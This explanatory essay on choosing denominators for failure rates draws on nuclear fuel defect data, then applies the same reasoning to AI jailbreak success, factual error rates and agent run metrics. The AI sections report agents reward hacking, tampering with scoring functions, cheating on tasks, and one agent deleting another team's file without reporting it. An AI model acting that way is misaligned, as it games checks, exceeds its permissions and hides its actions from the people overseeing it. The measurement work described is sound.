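# Choosing denominators for failure and defect rates, from nuclear fuel to AI jailbreaks

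## What a failure rate is, shown with nine nuclear fuel defects

A failure rate is a count of failures divided by some measure of the opportunity to fail, called the denominator. Engineers use failure rates to compare designs, set targets and notice when a process has gone wrong, and AI companies now publish them for the safeguards on their models. People who agree on every failure can still disagree about the denominator, because the same count can be divided by the number of parts, whole machines, hours of operation or occasions of use. The resulting rates may differ by orders of magnitude, and the choice of denominator sometimes reverses the ranking of rival products.

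Judah and Goodchild (2013) reported in *Assessment of Causes for Degrading Fuel Performance at Darlington NGS* that Darlington, a four-reactor nuclear power station in Ontario, had discharged nine defective fuel bundles since 2007. They gave the rate in three ways: 0.35 defects per reactor per year, about 0.006% of bundles, and about one in a million fuel elements.

Darlington's reactors are CANDU reactors, a Canadian heavy-water design. Their fuel is ceramic uranium pellets sealed inside metal tubes. Each filled tube is called an element, and manufacturers weld 37 elements together into a bundle, which goes into the reactor and comes out as one piece. *Canada's used nuclear fuel* (2024), a backgrounder from the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), compares a bundle to a fireplace log in size and shape and gives its mass as about 24 kilograms. For light-water reactors, the most common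 type elsewhere, the equivalent terms are rod and assembly. A defect is a hole or crack in a tube, through which radioactive material can leak into the coolant.

### The denominators behind the rates

Dividing the number of defects by a rate gives the rate's denominator. Nine divided by 0.35 is 25.7, so the nine defects occurred over about 26 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor over one calendar year. Four reactors accumulate that much between January 2007 and about June 2013, which fits a paper for a conference in September 2013. Nine is 0.006% of 150,000 bundles. At 37 elements each, those bundles contain about 5.6 million elements, so the failure rate is 1.6 per million elements. Judah and Goodchild gave this rate only to the nearest power of ten.

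Later figures support the 150,000. *Microscopic Examination of Unirradiated CANDU Fuel from Darlington Nuclear GS* (Ellison, Judah and colleagues, 2016) puts the station's consumption at approximately 23,000 bundles a year, or 148,000 over the period. *Nuclear Fuel Waste Projections in Canada* (Reilly, 2024) gives a typical output of 22,600 used bundles a year with all four reactors running, or 145,000 over the period.

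Judah and Goodchild gave no hourly rate, but one follows from their yearly figure. Twenty-six reactor-years are about 225,000 hours, so the nine defects come to about 4 per 100,000 reactor-hours.

| What the nine defects go over | Amount | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years | about 26 | 0.35 per reactor-year |
| Reactor-hours | about 225,000 | about 4 per 100,000 reactor-hours |
| Bundles | about 150,000 | 0.006%, or 6 per 100,000 bundles |
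| Elements | about 5.6 million | about 1.6 per million elements |

The hourly figure is based on all calendar hours, including those when a reactor was idle. *Performance Report for Darlington Nuclear* (2013), from the station's operator, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), gives a unit capability factor of 84.1% for the first quarter of 2013, which is roughly the share of full output the station was able to deliver. If that quarter was typical and all the missing output came from shutdowns, the rate would be closer to 4.8 per 100,000 operating hours.

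### What went into the count

A count is the number of events that meet some definition of failure. The nine counted at Darlington were fuel bundles that the station had already removed from its reactors. Judah and Goodchild suspected three more defects in fuel that was still in the core. Including them would bring the count to twelve and raise every rate in the table by a third. Whether to include fuel still in service in the calculation remains disputed, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published competing formulas.

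Inspectors examined only eight of the nine bundles. The other, a suspect bundle removed from Unit 1 in December 2007, went to a storage pool without inspection equipment, so it was counted on indirect evidence. The finding that no bundle had more than one failed element therefore came from the eight inspected bundles. Inspectors traced one defect to debris that had rubbed through a tube. The other eight defects had no settled cause in 2013, though Judah and Goodchild suspected sudden rises in power. The numerator for the rate of power-related failures is therefore eight, or fewer if some of those suspicions are wrong.

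Four of the nine defects came from Unit 1, three from Unit 2, two from Unit 4 and none from Unit 3. The total of 26 reactor-years includes Unit 3, which belongs in the denominator of a rate for the whole station because its fuel could have failed too. For Unit 1 alone, the rate would be about 0.62 defects per year.

The choice of period matters about as much. Three of the nine defects appeared in the four years from 2007 to 2010, a rate of 0.19 per reactor-year. The other six appeared between August 2011 and April 2013. Measured from the start of 2011, the rate was 0.62, more than three times the earlier rate. The published 0.35 is an average over both periods.

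It is also an average over different kinds of fuel, which makes 150,000 the wrong denominator for finding a manufacturing fault. All nine defective bundles were of a "long" design, 12.7 mm longer than the station's standard bundle, so the rate among long bundles must be higher than 0.006%. Ellison and colleagues, who studied the defects of 2010 to 2014, found that most of the defective bundles had serial numbers in two ranges, one of 2,786 bundles and one of 4,713. Even a single defect among those 7,499 bundles would be a rate of 0.013%, twice the figure the station reported for all its fuel.

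### Proportions and rates over time

Two of the figures in the table, 6 per 100,000 bundles and 4 per 100,000 reactor-hours, are close only by coincidence. The bundle figure is a proportion, the share of bundles that failed, so it doesn't involve time and cannot exceed 100%. The reactor-hour figure is a rate over time. Its size depends on the unit of time (the same rate is 0.35 per reactor-year), and it has no upper limit, since a bad enough reactor could have several defects a year.

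To convert between the proportion of defective bundles and the hourly defect rate, an analyst has to know the exposure, which is the amount of opportunity to fail, in items, hours, trips, attempts or users. At Darlington, the reactors used 150,000 bundles in 225,000 reactor-hours, or two-thirds of a bundle per reactor-hour. Dividing 4 defects per 100,000 reactor-hours by that figure gives 6 defects per 100,000 bundles. If the reactors had used bundles twice as fast and still had nine defects, the proportion would have halved and the hourly rate would have stayed the same.

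The time that each bundle spends in the reactor is exposure as well. Suppose that a bundle has a constant small chance λ of failing in any hour, and that it stays in the reactor for T hours. The chance that it fails before removal is

1 − e^(−λT) ≈ λT,

where the approximation holds as long as λT is small. A bundle stays in a reactor for 12 to 20 months, according to NWMO's *Canada's used nuclear fuel*, a web page with the same title as the backgrounder. Take two stations with the same λ, one at each end of that range. The station with the longer stay will report a proportion of failed bundles two-thirds higher, though its fuel is no worse hour for hour. Run backwards, the formula turns Darlington's 0.006% into something between 4 and 7 failures per billion bundle-hours, and without a better figure for the stay there is no way to narrow that down.

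Such figures can be hard to pin down. In *Fuel Defect Detection and Location Methods at Pickering Nuclear Generating Station*, Vizmuller (2016) described OPG's other nuclear station as having 772,800 elements in its reactors, which is 27,600 bundles at 28 elements each. The station loaded about 17,000 bundles a year, so the average bundle would stay in for about 590 days. Vizmuller put the average at about 365 days. Perhaps the shorter figure counts only days at full power, or describes only the busiest channels. An hourly failure rate based on 365 days would be about 60% higher than one based on 590.

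Darlington had three fuel defects in 2024, according to OPG's *2025 Benchmarking Report* (2025). Averaged over the station's four reactors, that is 0.75 defects per reactor-year. But one reactor was out for refurbishment all year and another until the last quarter, and the operator removes all the fuel from a reactor before refurbishing it. A reactor without fuel has no exposure to fuel defects, and for the reactors that had fuel, the rate was between 1.3 and 1.5.

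Assuming a constant λ is also a convenience, and at Darlington the assumption was probably false. Fuelling machines there push fresh bundles into a channel and shift the older ones along. All nine defective bundles had moved from the second position in their channel to the sixth, which sharply raised their power. Except in the bundle with the debris, the first signs of a leak came between 78 and 172 days after that move. If the move did the damage, the number of such moves is a better measure of the opportunity to fail than hours in the core. Judah and Goodchild reasoned this way. They reviewed the severe moves since 2000, found that some channels had undergone a great many, and concluded from the eight suspected failures that the chance of damaging any one bundle was not high.

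### Low by industry standards, and still unacceptable

The rate alone doesn't tell us whether nine defects were too many. Judah and Goodchild called the rate low by industry standards but unacceptable, because OPG had a "zero defect" policy.

The first half of that judgment is easy to support. Manzer, of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, and a co-author reported that fewer than 0.1% of the more than 1.3 million bundles used in Canadian reactors by 1996 had developed defects. They put the rate per element at close to one in 100,000, about six times Darlington's. Montin, Judah and Scott of OPG, in *OPG Fuel Surveillance Program* (2005), had called fuel performance good when the bundle defect rate was well below 0.01%, and Darlington's 0.006% is not obviously worse than that.

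A leaking element adds to the radiation dose of operators and maintenance staff, may release fission products to the environment, and makes work for the people who have to find and remove the bundle. Judah and Goodchild also listed the effect on the company's reputation and the administrative trouble that follows an audit. These problems are no smaller because 5.6 million other elements stayed intact. Without waiting for a proven cause, the station adopted guidelines against the most severe moves, such as those that would leave a bundle above 760 kilowatts. The manufacturer later made the pellets slightly smaller and less dense. Ellison and colleagues reported that by August 2016 all four reactors were running without fuel defects.

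How well Darlington did in 2024 depends on the measure. It had three fuel defects against a target of zero. OPG benchmarks its fuel by an index of radioactivity in the coolant, in microcuries per gram, which does not count defects. In OPG's comparison, Darlington's index for 2024 was 0.000161. That was well below the 0.0005 that earns full marks from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but about 160 times the median for CANDU stations.

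### The same problem with AI models

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to help with something its developer meant it to refuse. An attempt is one prompt and the model's response. A goal is one harmful request that an attacker wants fulfilled, however many attempts it takes. If an attacker has ten goals, makes 100 attempts at each, and gets one harmful answer for each of five goals and none for the rest, the success rate is 0.5% per attempt (5 of 1,000) and 50% per goal (5 of 10). A goal contains attempts much as a fuel bundle contains elements, but the manufacturer fixes the number of elements in a bundle, while an attacker can make more attempts at any goal.

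People disagree about which denominator to use. Engineers differ on whether to count failures per part or per whole unit, and on whether to divide by everything in service or only by what has left it. For equipment that runs continuously or waits to be needed, the options include operating hours, trips and demands (occasions on which a system has to act). For jailbreaks, the main disagreement is whether to divide by attempts or by goals, though some people would measure the hours and money an attacker has to spend. For failures in ordinary use, a company can divide by messages, conversations or users.

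## Counting per part or per whole unit

Gentilly 2, a single CANDU reactor in Quebec, had used about 60,000 fuel bundles by 1997, and 21 of them were defective. *Fuel Condition in Canadian CANDU 6 Reactors* (Hu, Macici and colleagues, 1997) gives the defect rate as 0.035% of bundles or 0.001% of elements. Each bundle has 37 elements, so the 60,000 bundles contained about 2.22 million. If each defective bundle had one failed element, the element rate before rounding was 9.5 per million, and the bundle rate was 37 times higher for the same 21 failures.

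### Arguments for the element and for the bundle

The argument for counting fuel elements is that they fail individually. A bad weld or a piece of debris can open one element's tube and leave its neighbours intact, so the number of elements is the number of places where the fault could have happened. An engineer needs that number to tell whether a new welding process is better than the old one.

Counting elements also helps when bundle designs have different numbers of them. Lau, Inch and colleagues, in *Canadian CANDU Fuel Development Program and Recent Fuel Operating Experience*, note that the Pickering stations use 28-element bundles while the other Canadian stations use 37-element ones. If one bundle in 10,000 leaked at both kinds of station, and each leaking bundle had one failed element, the element failure rate would be 3.6 per million for the 28-element bundles and 2.7 per million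 for the 37-element ones.

The effect is much bigger between reactor types. The IAEA's *Review of Fuel Failures in Water Cooled Reactors* (2010) covers 1994 to 2006. In that period, 0.1 of every 1,000 bundles discharged from Canadian CANDU reactors leaked, compared with 13.8 of every 1,000 assemblies from pressurised-water reactors (PWRs), the most common light-water design. The PWR rate was 138 times as high. But a PWR assembly holds about 250 rods, many more than a CANDU bundle. Per million rods, the rates were 3.5 for CANDU reactors and 86.8 for PWRs, a factor of 25.

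Counting failures per metre of tube would shrink the gap again. A CANDU element is about half a metre long and a typical PWR rod has about 3.7 metres of fuel, so CANDU fuel would then be only three or four times better. PWR rods also stay in the reactor for years longer. Counting per part corrects for how many parts a designer puts in one package, but not for differences between the parts, such as their length or time in the reactor.

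The argument for counting bundles is that operators work with whole bundles rather than single elements, both when they search for a leak and when they remove fuel from a running reactor. At Gentilly 2, a monitor for radioactive gases in the coolant gave the first sign of a leak and showed which of the two coolant loops it was in. Operators then measured neutrons in samples from each channel's outlet, which narrowed the search to a pair of bundles.

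As at Darlington, a leak causes the same trouble no matter how many other tubes are intact. One failed rod in a boiling-water reactor can cost its owner more than $1 million in lost time, fuel and replacement power, according to an estimate from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry body, quoted in *Analysis of Fuel Reliability / Fuel Failure Causes and Mitigation* (Onufriev, 2005).

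There is also a practical reason to count assemblies: the number that have failed is better known than the number of failed rods. Inspectors find leaking assemblies by "sipping", a test for radioactive material escaping from the fuel. To count the leaking rods inside an assembly, inspectors use ultrasonic testing or a laboratory examination, which they do less often. The IAEA acknowledges that the exact numbers of failed rods are "simply not known", while the number of failed assemblies is fairly accurate. Its expert group recommended failed assemblies per 1,000 discharged as the first key index of fuel reliability, and EPRI and the French utility EDF also count failures by assembly. However, Onufriev observed in 2005 that more and more specialists preferred failed rods per million.

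### Converting a part rate into a whole-unit rate

Suppose a whole has n parts, each part fails with probability p, and the whole fails if any part does. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them survive is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the whole fails is

1 − (1 − p)^n = np − [n(n − 1)/2]p² + …

When np is small, the later terms hardly matter, so the answer is close to np. For Gentilly 2, np is 37 × 9.5 per million, or 0.035%, and the approximation is off by less than one part in 5,000.

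The approximation becomes less accurate as parts become less reliable. With 37 parts that each fail 1% of the time, np is 37% and the true figure is 31%. At 5% per part, np is 185%, which can't be a probability, and the true figure is 85%.

A more serious problem is clustering, the tendency of failures to fall together in the same unit. Let m be the average number of failed parts in a failed whole. The total number of failed parts is then m times the number of failed wholes, whatever the cause of the failures, and so

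share of wholes that fail = np/m.

If a unit has n parts that each fail at rate p, and a failed unit contains m failed parts on average, the unit failure rate is np/m. When reliable parts fail independently, m is very close to 1, so the unit rate is close to np. When all the parts in a unit always fail together, m equals n and the unit rate equals p. The part rate alone therefore only narrows the unit rate to between p and np. For PWR fuel, with an average rod failure rate of 86.8 per million and 250 rods in an assembly, that means between 0.009% and 2.2% of assemblies fail.

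### The number of leaking rods in a leaking assembly

Since the number of failed rods is mostly unknown, the IAEA estimates the rod failure rate by multiplying the number of leaking assemblies by an assumed average number of leaking rods in each, then dividing by the total number of rods. Its earlier review, covering 1987 to 1994, used an average of 1.3 for PWRs, based on American experience. For the 2010 review, it had data on about 600 failed PWR assemblies, which averaged 1.6 leaking rods each. For the same number of leaking assemblies, replacing 1.3 with 1.6 raises the estimated rod failure rate by 23%.

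In the agency's worked example for Japan in 2006, two of 816 discharged PWR assemblies were leaking. The 816 assemblies held 197,394 rods in total. At the newer value of 1.6 leaking rods per leaking assembly, the two assemblies count as 3.2 leaking rods, or 16.2 per million. At the older value of 1.3, they would count as 2.6 rods, or 13.2 per million. An average over 600 assemblies is a poor guide to how many rods leaked in only two. If the actual number was two, the rate was 10.1 per million, and if it was four, the rate was 20.3.

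The choice of m can change which type of reactor looks worse. Boiling-water reactors (BWRs), the other main light-water type, had 4.4 leaking assemblies per 1,000, about a third of the PWR rate of 13.8. Most of that difference comes from the BWRs' smaller assemblies, which hold about 75 rods. The published rates per million rods are closer, at 64.7 for BWRs, using an m of 1.1, and 86.8 for PWRs, using an m of 1.6. If m were 1 for both, so that each leaking assembly counted as one failure, the rates would be about 59 for BWRs and 54 for PWRs, making BWRs slightly worse.

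Counting failures per whole unit can be reasonable. If one loose piece of metal wears through three neighbouring rods, an engineer looking for causes has one event to explain, though a radiation specialist has three leaks to worry about.

The average of 1.6 failed rods per failed assembly is evidence that failures cluster. If rods failed independently at 86.8 per million, a failed assembly of 250 rods would contain 1.01 failed rods on average, and only about one failed assembly in 90 would have more than one failed rod.

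Cattenom 3, a French PWR, was an extreme case. In the operating cycle that ended in early 2001, 92 rods leaked in 28 assemblies, an average of 3.3 per affected assembly. With m at 1.6, the IAEA formula would have given an estimate of 45 leaking rods, about half the true number. A French reactor of that size holds 193 assemblies of 264 rods each. If the 92 leaks had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 73 assemblies instead of 28.

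The rods in those 28 assemblies shared operating conditions as well as a design. Onufriev attributed the damage partly to coolant flowing sideways through the core, which made the rods vibrate and wear near the lowest supporting grid, and partly to the long time some assemblies had spent in the most demanding positions. Something similar happened at Loviisa 2 in Finland in 1995, where nine assemblies contained more than 28 leaking rods. At the agency's earlier value of m for that type of reactor, 1.1, they would have contained about ten.

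Leaking assemblies also cluster, in a minority of reactors. The IAEA uses 60 assemblies as an example of the batch a reactor discharges when it refuels. At a rate of 13.8 leaking assemblies per 1,000, 43% of such batches would have no leaks if failures were independent. But 76.6% of the PWRs that refuelled in an average year had none (the average leaves out American reactors before 2000).

### Why two reactor types change places

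An operator may care more about electricity than about rods or assemblies. Onufriev gave world average failure rates for 1991 to 1994 both per 100,000 rods and per gigawatt of generating capacity. Western pressurised-water reactors (PWRs) had the highest rate per rod, while Russian-designed ones (WWERs) had the highest rate per gigawatt.

| Reactor type | Failed rods per 100,000 rods, per year | Gigawatts per 100,000 rods | Failed rods per gigawatt, per year |
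|---|---|---|---|
| Western PWR | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| WWER | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| BWR | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The middle column explains the reversal. Dividing the rate per 100,000 rods by the gigawatts that 100,000 rods support gives the rate per gigawatt: 2.9/2.4 is 1.2, and 2.3/1.4 is 1.6. A WWER needs about 71,000 rods for each gigawatt and a Western PWR about 42,000. Each WWER rod was less likely to leak, but there were 70% more of them for the same capacity. (The power figures are from the end of 2004, though they reproduce the earlier rates to the decimal place.)

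So a fuel designer comparing the two kinds of rod would prefer the WWER's, but a country choosing how to supply ten gigawatts with the fewest leaks would prefer the Western PWR. Onufriev warns that neither denominator accounts for how heavily the reactors ran or how much energy the fuel had produced.

For 1995 to 2004, excluding Japan, Onufriev estimated 1.8 failed rods per 100,000 in PWRs and 2.5 in WWERs. The WWERs were now worse both per rod and per gigawatt, so the earlier reversal was gone. Excluding an older version of the WWER lowers the WWER rate to 1.0 per 100,000. Assuming the same power per rod as before, that is about 0.7 failed rods per gigawatt, against 0.75 for the PWRs. The newer WWERs therefore did far better than the PWRs per rod and about the same per gigawatt.

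### Defects per million opportunities

Factories that make many different products have the same difficulty. A circuit board with 1,000 solder joints will usually have more defects than one with 50, even if the soldering is equally good. A common remedy is to divide by opportunities, meaning the places or ways in which a unit could be defective:

defects per million opportunities = 1,000,000 × defects / (units × opportunities per unit).

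Six Sigma, a quality programme that began at Motorola in the 1980s, measures defects per million opportunities and has a target of 3.4. This measure lets a manager compare a simple product with a complicated one, or a soldering line with a billing office.

The usual objection is that someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity. Suppose a factory finds 50 defects in 1,000 boards. If each of the 200 solder joints on a board counts as one opportunity, the rate is 250 defects per million opportunities. If the engineers also count two opportunities for each of 100 components, which could be missing or the wrong way round, each board has 400 opportunities and the rate falls to 125 per million, even though the boards have the same 50 defects.

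Fuel makers could do the same. Each CANDU element has a welded cap at each end, so a 37-element bundle has 74 welds. Dividing Gentilly 2's 21 defects by welds instead of elements would cut the rate from 9.5 to 4.7 per million.

Defenders of the measure reply that an opportunity should be something that can actually go wrong and that someone checks, and that the list should stay fixed once measurement starts. These rules are enough for tracking one product over time, because a constant number of opportunities cancels out of the comparison. They work less well for comparing companies, because each can draw up its own list. The customer's risk also depends on the number of opportunities in the product. At 3.4 defects per million opportunities, if defects occur independently, about 0.14% of products with 400 opportunities would have at least one defect, compared with 29% of products with 100,000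 opportunities.

### Factual errors per claim and per answer

An AI model's answer is made up of claims. A developer may want the error rate per claim, because it measures how reliable the model's claims are, however many it makes. A user who acts on the answer has more reason to care whether it contains any serious mistake.

OpenAI published both rates in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety and performance report for the GPT-5 models. The test prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could search the web.

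| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% |

o3 was marginally more accurate than GPT-4o when measured per claim, but less accurate when measured per answer. The unit also affects the size of an improvement. The main GPT-5 model made 26% fewer errors per claim than GPT-4o and gave 44% fewer answers with a major error.

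These two columns can't be converted into each other, even if you know the number of claims per answer. If an answer has seven claims and each is wrong 4.5% of the time, independently, then 28% of answers should contain an error. OpenAI's figure for the GPT-5 thinking model is 4.8%. Part of the gap comes from the numerators, since the claim rate includes minor errors and the answer rate includes only major ones. Clustering probably explains some of the rest, because a model that misunderstands a question is likely to get several claims wrong in the same answer, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers.

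By contrast, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported that individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but whole answers were only 18% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI used prompts where users had flagged factual mistakes, so errors were presumably common, and that alone could explain the difference. When most answers contain several errors, removing a third of the errors leaves many answers with at least one. For example, if each answer makes ten independent claims and the share of false claims falls by a third, from 15% to 10%, the share of answers with an error falls from 80% to 65%, a relative drop of 19%.

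Developers can also improve either figure without making the model more accurate. Padding answers with safe, obvious statements lowers the rate per claim, much as listing more opportunities for defects lowers a factory's rate per opportunity. Shortening answers lowers the rate per answer. Publishing the number of claims per answer alongside both rates would reveal either change.

### Errors per step and per run

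An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in a series of steps, such as searching files or running commands. A run is one complete execution of a task. If each step independently has a 1% chance of an error, about 63% of 100-step runs will contain at least one error.

That does not mean 63% of the runs fail. An agent can notice and correct a mistake, so a run can succeed even though one of its steps failed. An agent can also misread the task at the start, carry out the other 99 steps without error, and still produce the wrong result. The rate per step helps someone repairing the agent see where errors occur, but someone who wants the work done needs the rate per run. Steps are also about as hard to define consistently as opportunities, since one developer may count every command and another only every message.

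The formula can still serve as a baseline. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that scores the work. Taking such a shortcut is called reward hacking. The models did the tasks either singly or in chains, with longer chains representing longer work. If a model took shortcuts in a share p of single tasks, and did so independently and at the same rate in each task of a chain of k, then a share 1 − (1 − p)^k of the chains would contain at least one shortcut. A higher observed share would suggest that longer work makes shortcuts more likely, while a lower one would suggest that shortcuts cluster in the same chains.

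Sometimes the whole that matters is a series of runs. A shop that uses an agent to process refunds needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, therefore measured the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs at the same task, averaged over tasks. They called this pass^k. To estimate it, they ran each task n times, counted the successes c, and calculated

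C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, for instance, the estimate for k = 4 is 15/70, or 21%. Simply raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, which is too high on average. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks overall, and on the retail tasks it succeeded in all of eight runs less than 25% of the time.

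An agent does better on this measure when its failures cluster on particular tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. One has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 43%. The other always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its all-of-eight rate is 90%. The second agent is easier to use because its owner can find the tasks it can't do and give them to someone else. Clustering has the opposite effect for an attacker who makes repeated jailbreak attempts at one goal, because the attacker needs only one success and clustering lowers the average chance of getting it.

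### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the AI security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The unit is the run, and each of the 20 models is scored by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

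Faisal also wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, which can't be right because one scenario out of 25 is already 4%. The share of scenarios in which a model ever cheats can't be worked out from its average rate per run. Claude Opus 5.5 could average roughly 4% of runs by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating about once in 25 runs of every scenario. Faisal reports that the testers ran each variant of a scenario five times. Those five runs would show cheating at least once in about 19% of variants if it were evenly spread, but in about 4% if it were all in one scenario.

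Another test suggests that cheating rates can vary widely between kinds of task. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers ten categories of task and plants a ready-made answer where the agent can find it. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports. A company that wants reports written would learn very little from the average of those two rates.

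A run also counts once, however many times the agent cheats in it and however much damage it does. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and never reported doing so. The published rate counts that run the same as one in which an agent games a harmless check.

Some runs also give a model more opportunity to cheat than others. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, nearly three times its 4.1% rate on the tracker. CheatBench deliberately baits the agent, so a higher rate is expected there. The tracker rate is also uncertain, with a published interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and repeated runs of one scenario add less information than the same number of different scenarios.

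In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan warns that agents get chances to cheat like these many times a day, so even a small rate adds up. The conversion formula gives an agent that cheats in 0.8% of such runs a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs, if the runs are independent. If the cheating is concentrated in one kind of task, a company that never assigns that task may see none, while a company that assigns it every day could see far more than the average.

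## Counting everything in service or only what has left service

To calculate a failure rate for fuel rods, an engineer has to decide which intact rods to count alongside the failed ones. A light-water reactor shuts down every year or two to refuel. During the outage, operators remove part of the fuel, often between a fifth and a third, and leave the rest in for another cycle. They also check which assemblies are leaking. When the IAEA compared published failure rates for its 2010 review, it found three denominators in use: all the rods in all operating reactors, the rods in reactors that had an outage that year, and the rods in the batches that those reactors discharged.

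### Two leaking rods and three failure rates

The IAEA's example has four reactors, each with 160 assemblies of 250 rods. In one year, two of the reactors refuel and discharge 60 assemblies each, while the other two run without a break. Operators find two leaking assemblies, with one leaking rod in each.

| Rods counted | Calculation | Number of rods | Failed rods per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operating reactors | 4 × 160 × 250 | 160,000 | 12.5 |
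| Reactors with an outage | 2 × 160 × 250 | 80,000 | 25 |
| Discharged batches | 2 × 60 × 250 | 30,000 | about 67 |

All three rates are correct, but they cover different lengths of time. Half the reactors refuel each year, so a reactor runs for two years between outages. Each outage replaces 60 of 160 assemblies, so an assembly stays in the reactor for an average of 2.67 cycles, or 5.3 years. If refueling and failures at the four reactors continue at this pace, a rod has a 12.5 in a million chance of failing in any one year, 25 in a million over a two-year cycle, and 67 in a million over its whole stay.

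More generally, let D be the number of failures in a year, N the number of rods in service and B the number that leave service each year. Then

D/B = (D/N) × (N/B),

and N/B is the average stay in years, provided that the number in service is steady. D/N is a rate over time and D/B is a proportion, the same distinction as between Darlington's hourly rate and its share of defective bundles.

The two figures differ for anything that stays in service for more than a year. Suppose a college has 1,000 students on four-year courses, and 250 leave each year, including ten who drop out. The dropout rate is 1% of students per year, or 4% of leavers.

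### The argument for discharged fuel

The IAEA's 1998 review divided by the number of rods in all operating reactors. Its next review, in 2010, introduced the discharged batch as the main denominator because the older method counts intact and failed fuel differently. An intact assembly is counted in the denominator every year it stays in the core, but a failed one is counted in the numerator only once, when it comes out.

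At the time, EPRI and EDF divided failed assemblies by all the assemblies in reactors that had an outage that year. According to the IAEA, this may understate the defect rate by a factor of three to five, depending on the size of the reload. In the four-reactor example the factor is 2.7, because 2 of 320 assemblies is 6.3 per 1,000 and 2 of 120 is 16.7 per 1,000.

The lower figure does understate the share of assemblies that will leak before they leave service for good. A utility buying 1,000 assemblies wants to know that share, and would expect far too few leaks if it relied on the lower figure. But EPRI and EDF's denominator also has some merit. Operators generally have to open a light-water reactor to identify a leaking assembly, so the count could only have included leaking assemblies from reactors with an outage. The IAEA itself considers only reactors with an outage when it reports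 the share of reactors free of leaks.

Dividing by discharged fuel is also misleading when fuel leaves at an uneven pace. Suppose one of the four reactors has one leaking assembly at every outage, or 16.7 per 1,000 discharged. When the reactor closes for good, it discharges all 160 assemblies at once, and one leak becomes 6.3 per 1,000 even though the fuel is no better. When the IAEA totals light-water reactors' experience with reloads, it leaves out the years in which they started up or closed.

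### The argument for the core inventory

One practical advantage of the older method is that anyone can look up how many rods a reactor holds, but until 2007 the IAEA collected failure data without asking for the size of each reload.

Another is continuity. The 2010 review gave rates by both methods, and its series for rods in the core goes back to 1987. In that series, the PWR failure rate fell from 45.5 rods per million in 1987–1990 to 13.1 in 2003–2006. The rate per million discharged rods was 86.8 for 1994–2006. Someone who compared that with the 45.5 would conclude that PWR fuel had become almost twice as bad, when it had improved a great deal.

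The core rate is also the one for estimating how many rods will fail this year. A large French PWR has about 51,000 rods, so at the 1994–2006 world average core rate of 18.2 per million, it would have about one new leaking rod a year. The discharge rate of 86.8 per million gives more than four, which is the number to expect from that many rods over their whole time in the reactor.

Targets also need a specified denominator. Many in the industry would like to reach one failed rod per million. The IAEA calculated that for all the world's PWRs together, this would allow eight or nine leaking rods a year if the rate is per million rods in cores, but only two or three if it is per million rods in reloads.

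### Does the risk come with the assembly or with time?

The better method for comparing fuel depends partly on why rods fail. Suppose a reactor with 160 assemblies has one leak per outage, and its operator cuts each reload from 60 assemblies to 40. Each assembly then stays in the core for four cycles instead of 2.67.

If the leaks come from debris that circulates in the coolant at a steady rate, there will still be one per outage. The core rate stays at 6.3 per 1,000 assemblies, while the discharge rate rises from 16.7 to 25. If the leaks come from bad welds, the same share of assemblies will leak however long they stay in the core. The discharge rate then stays at 16.7, while the core rate falls to 4.2. Which rate stays stable therefore depends on whether the risk accumulates with time in service or is built into the assembly.

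The IAEA attributed 55% of PWR fuel failures in 1994–2006 to rods rubbing against the grids that hold them, 11% to debris and 5% to manufacturing, with 25% unexplained. Rubbing and debris both damage rods over time, which is a reason to prefer the core rate. But a rod that wears thin is more likely to fail late in its time in the core than early, and neither method accounts for that.

The choice of denominator reversed the ranking of European and American BWRs for 1994–2006. Per million rods discharged, Europe had 101.4 leaking rods and the United States had 78.9. Per million rods in cores, Europe had 14.0 and the United States had 14.2. The IAEA's explanation is that most European BWRs refuelled every 11 to 12 months in small batches, while American ones ran for 17 to 21 months between refuellings and replaced more fuel at a time.

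Dividing the discharge rate by the core rate gives the average time a rod spent in the core, which was about 7.2 years in Europe and 5.6 in the United States. The rods performed equally well per year in the core, but more of the European ones leaked before removal because they stayed in longer. The IAEA calls the discharge method more realistic, but the core rates seem fairer here for judging whose rods were sturdier.

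### Reactors that refuel while running

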